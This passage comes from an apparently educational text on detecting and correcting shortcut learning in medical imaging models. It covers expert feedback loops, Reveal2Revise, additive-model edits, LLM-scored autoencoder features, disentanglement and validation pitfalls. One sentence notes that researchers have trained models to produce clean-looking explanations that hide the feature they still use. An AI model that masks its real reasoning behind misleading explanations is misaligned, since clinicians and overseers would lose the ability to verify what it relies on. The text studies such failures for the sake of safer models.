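2. **Correct.** The expert can correct the label, the explanation or both. A prediction may be right although the explanation points to a hospital tag.
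3. **Revise.** The developers train the model on the correction and return to the first step.

The expert's mask can replace $A$ in the loss above, as in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). Alternatively, developers can add copies of the image with the same label but random content in the marked region, so that the region no longer predicts the label.

If a query rule selects only uncertain cases, the expert may never see a tagged image, because a model is often most confident when its shortcut is present. Reviewing a random sample of confident predictions from every hospital would reduce this risk.

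Another version of the loop uses counterfactual images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters each training image until the model changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the disease itself has changed. If a pinker tint changed the prediction from "healthy" to "cancer", a pathologist would say that the tissue is still healthy, and the tinted image would be added to the training data with that label. The pathologist does not have to interpret a heat map or know about the tint beforehand. However, the teacher in the study's experiments was a model trained on balanced data, so the results do not show how well the loop works with a clinician who is sometimes unsure.

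### Correcting a concept inside the network

A mask cannot mark a tint that covers the whole image, and drawing thousands of masks takes a lot of time. Reveal2Revise avoids both problems by locating the unwanted concept inside the network. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extend it with tools that help experts label images:

1. **Reveal.** Software groups the images or the network's internal features by how the network uses them. Experts inspect unusual groups and decide whether each is a shortcut or valid medicine.
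2. **Model.** From images with and without the artefact, the developers calculate a direction $h$ in the network's activations $a(x)$. One version is $h=\mathrm{Cov}(a,t)/\mathrm{Var}(t)$, where $t$ is 1 if the artefact is present. This is the activation pattern from the section on suppressors, applied inside the network.
3. **Label.** The score $h^\top a(x)$ ranks the other images by how strongly they seem to contain the artefact. A person checks the highest-ranked ones, corrects the labels and recalculates $h$.
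4. **Revise.** The developers can continue training with the penalty $(\nabla_a f\cdot h)^2$, which discourages the output from changing along $h$. They can also remove the artefact's component from the activations without further training.
5. **Re-evaluate.** They add the artefact to test images of every class and check whether accuracy holds up.

The team applied this to skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. It found real artefacts, including rulers beside skin lesions and pacemakers in chest X-rays. Some shortcuts were harder to find because they were so common that they did not look unusual. The correction results cover only artefacts that the researchers had inserted into one class themselves. This table shows the accuracy on test images with the artefact added to every class, before and after training with the internal penalty:

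| Task | Inserted artefact | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Black microscope ring | 28% → 76% | 27% → 31% |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 62% → 96% | 42% → 42% |
| Enlarged heart | Extra brightness | 44% → 79% | 25% → 31% |

The penalty worked well in the convolutional network and hardly affected its accuracy on clean images. It did almost nothing in the vision transformer, even though the measured sensitivity to the artefact fell to zero in all three tasks. A developer who checked only that measure would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had fixed the transformer.

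The heart recordings show the opposite mismatch. The team had added noise to half the training recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. With noise in every test recording, the uncorrected network reported this condition in 43% of patients who did not have it. A penalty on the noisy stretch lowered that to 32%, although the share of the heat map on the noise rose from 48% to 57%. The internal penalty lowered it to 9%, and removing the artefact's component lowered it to 2%. Most of the problem was not visible in overall accuracy, which even before correction was 94% with noise and 96% without.

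Removing a component can also damage the rest of the network. In another convolutional network, removing one for every image cut accuracy on clean skin photographs from 85% to 42%. Removing it only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact seemed to be present, kept accuracy at 84%.

### Editing an additive model by hand

Clinicians can correct an additive model without these methods because each feature has its own curve. In a hypothetical version of the pneumonia model, a patient's asthma term is −0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the other terms add up to −1.5.

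| Asthma term | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.0 | 12% |
| 0, removed | −1.5 | 18% |
| +0.5, set by a clinician | −1.0 | 27% |

Editing the asthma term after training leaves the other curves unchanged. If the developers instead deleted asthma from the records and retrained the model, overlapping features such as chronic lung disease could take on some of its effect. Even after a direct edit, the clinician should check the curves for related diseases and any terms that pair asthma with another feature.

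We cannot tell from the hospital's records which row is right, because the learned value of −0.5 would score best in an ordinary test on them. Choosing between 0 and +0.5 requires either evidence from asthmatic patients who did not automatically receive intensive care or a judgement based on other medical knowledge.

### An AI agent in place of the expert

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of an expert to decide which internal features are shortcuts. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the main shortcut was the chest drain. Half of the 1,152 training X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so a network could fit the labels equally well by detecting either one.

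The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, scored each one from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to mark a spurious cue instead of the disease. It scored 38 features at 8 or more, including features for drains, ECG leads, printed text and image borders. The team used these features to find the internal directions that distinguish images with these cues from images without them, then penalised the classifier for relying on those directions.

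The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of disease and drain. It was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Several corrections based on the agent's scores matched or exceeded 56.0%.

This is a promising way to save experts' time, but the test included only 25 patients per combination. For a single group of that size, an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The procedure also still required drain labels, both to balance the 600 X-rays used to calculate the directions and to choose the settings. An agent can recognise a drain from general medical knowledge, but that knowledge may not include local facts, such as one hospital's assay reading too high or its sickest patients being scanned on a particular machine.

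### Fixes that need no explanation

If the developers already know the shortcut, they can correct the data directly. Rebalancing shows the model rare combinations more often during training. Disentanglement divides the network's internal features into a part $z_1$ for the disease and a part $z_2$ for the shortcut, and penalises any statistical dependence $D$ between them:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2).$$

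Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and on detecting drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. In training, 95% of the images had the usual pairing of disease and shortcut. The table gives the AUC when the test data had no association between disease and shortcut, and when the association was reversed.

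| Method | Lung fluid, no association | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, no association | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

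Distance correlation and mutual information are two ways of measuring $D$. For lung fluid, rebalancing alone did almost as well as any other method. A simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the rebalanced network's disease features with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation lowered this to 54% but made almost no difference to the diagnosis. The benefit of disentanglement was clearer for drusen.

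Delzer and Bender compared explanation-based corrections with two fixes that do not use explanations. They used tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In one version, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. In the other version, only the cancer images came mostly from one hospital. They also classified the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with follicle size as a naturally occurring shortcut. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

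| Correction | Tissue, both classes skewed | Tissue, only cancer skewed | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| *Without explanations* | | | |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced images | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| *With explanations* | | | |
| Removing the shortcut's component | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
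| Internal penalty | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual images judged by a teacher | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better, but on these medical tasks that is true mainly when both classes are skewed. When only the cancer images were skewed, the least demanding fix performed best, and the counterfactual method lowered the accuracy of the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Bender helped develop the counterfactual method, and its teacher model was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not receive. Retraining the last layer was also at a disadvantage, because on the tissue images it had only 32 examples, all of which had already been used to train the network.

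Every correction in this comparison except the counterfactual method requires someone to label which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically by clustering heat maps. When both classes were skewed, the software grouped some slides by a black bar across the image and failed to separate the hospitals by colour. Rebalancing is therefore a sensible first attempt when the hospital or scanner is recorded. Explanations are more useful for finding unrecorded shortcuts.

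### How a correction can go wrong

An expert can mark a useful feature as irrelevant. In the earlier assay example, the model uses the site code to correct hospital B's readings. A reviewer might reasonably object to the code, but penalising it would stop the model from making that correction.

Experts can also disagree. If one radiologist marks the edge of the lung as irrelevant and another considers it essential, combining their masks would penalise evidence that one of them uses. Developers could leave disputed regions unmarked until they have tested them, or scale each region's penalty by the share of experts who marked it irrelevant. If the experts disagree because their hospitals work differently, neither solution is right, and developers may need separate corrections for each site.

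A network may be using a real sign of disease that clinicians do not know about. Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual behaviour can be clinically valid but rare, so being unusual is not enough reason to remove it. If removing a signal lowers accuracy at several new hospitals, including among patients for whom the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed, the signal may have been real.

The explanation may improve while the model keeps relying on the same information. Suppose a tag $t$ and a pattern of scanner noise $u$ both equal 1 at hospital B and 0 at hospital A, and $x$ is the real sign of disease. The models

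$$f=x+t\qquad\text{and}\qquad f=x+u$$

give identical predictions for every patient at both hospitals. A penalty on the tag can move the network from the first model to the second. The tag then disappears from the heat map, and editing it no longer changes the prediction, but the network still uses the hospital.

Fel and colleagues observed something similar in photographs of birds, where the background was the shortcut. When they penalised a fixed internal direction, the network began to represent the background along another one. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to produce clean-looking explanations while still using the feature the explanations hide.

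### Testing the corrected model

After a correction, the developers have to test the model on patients for whom the shortcut is absent or reversed, and at hospitals that supplied no training data, because a better-looking explanation is not evidence that the correction worked. If the shortcut is a chest drain, they need untreated patients with a collapsed lung and patients who have a drain but whose lung is no longer collapsed. They should report accuracy for each group separately.

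Ordinary validation data can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. When both classes of tissue images were skewed, Delzer and Bender's uncorrected network classified 99% of its validation images correctly but only 55.3% of a balanced test set. A developer who selected models by validation accuracy would have kept the shortcut. A balanced test may not reveal a shortcut either. In Müller and Berens' study, the uncorrected network for lung fluid had an AUC of 0.79 on both the original and the balanced test data, and only the reversed data showed how heavily it relied on sex.

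Developers who have no natural examples of the reversed pairing can add an artefact to existing images, as Pahde and colleagues did. This tests the model's response to that artefact but would miss the switch from the tag to scanner noise described above. Testing at a new hospital, where neither cue has its old association with the disease, is a better way to detect that switch. None of the 2025 and 2026 correction experiments described here tested a corrected model at a hospital absent from its training data.

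The final test must also use different patients from those used to choose the strength of the correction. In Delzer and Bender's skewed tissue data, each rare combination had only two validation images, so one changed prediction moved that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. A hospital with so few examples should collect more before it compares corrections.
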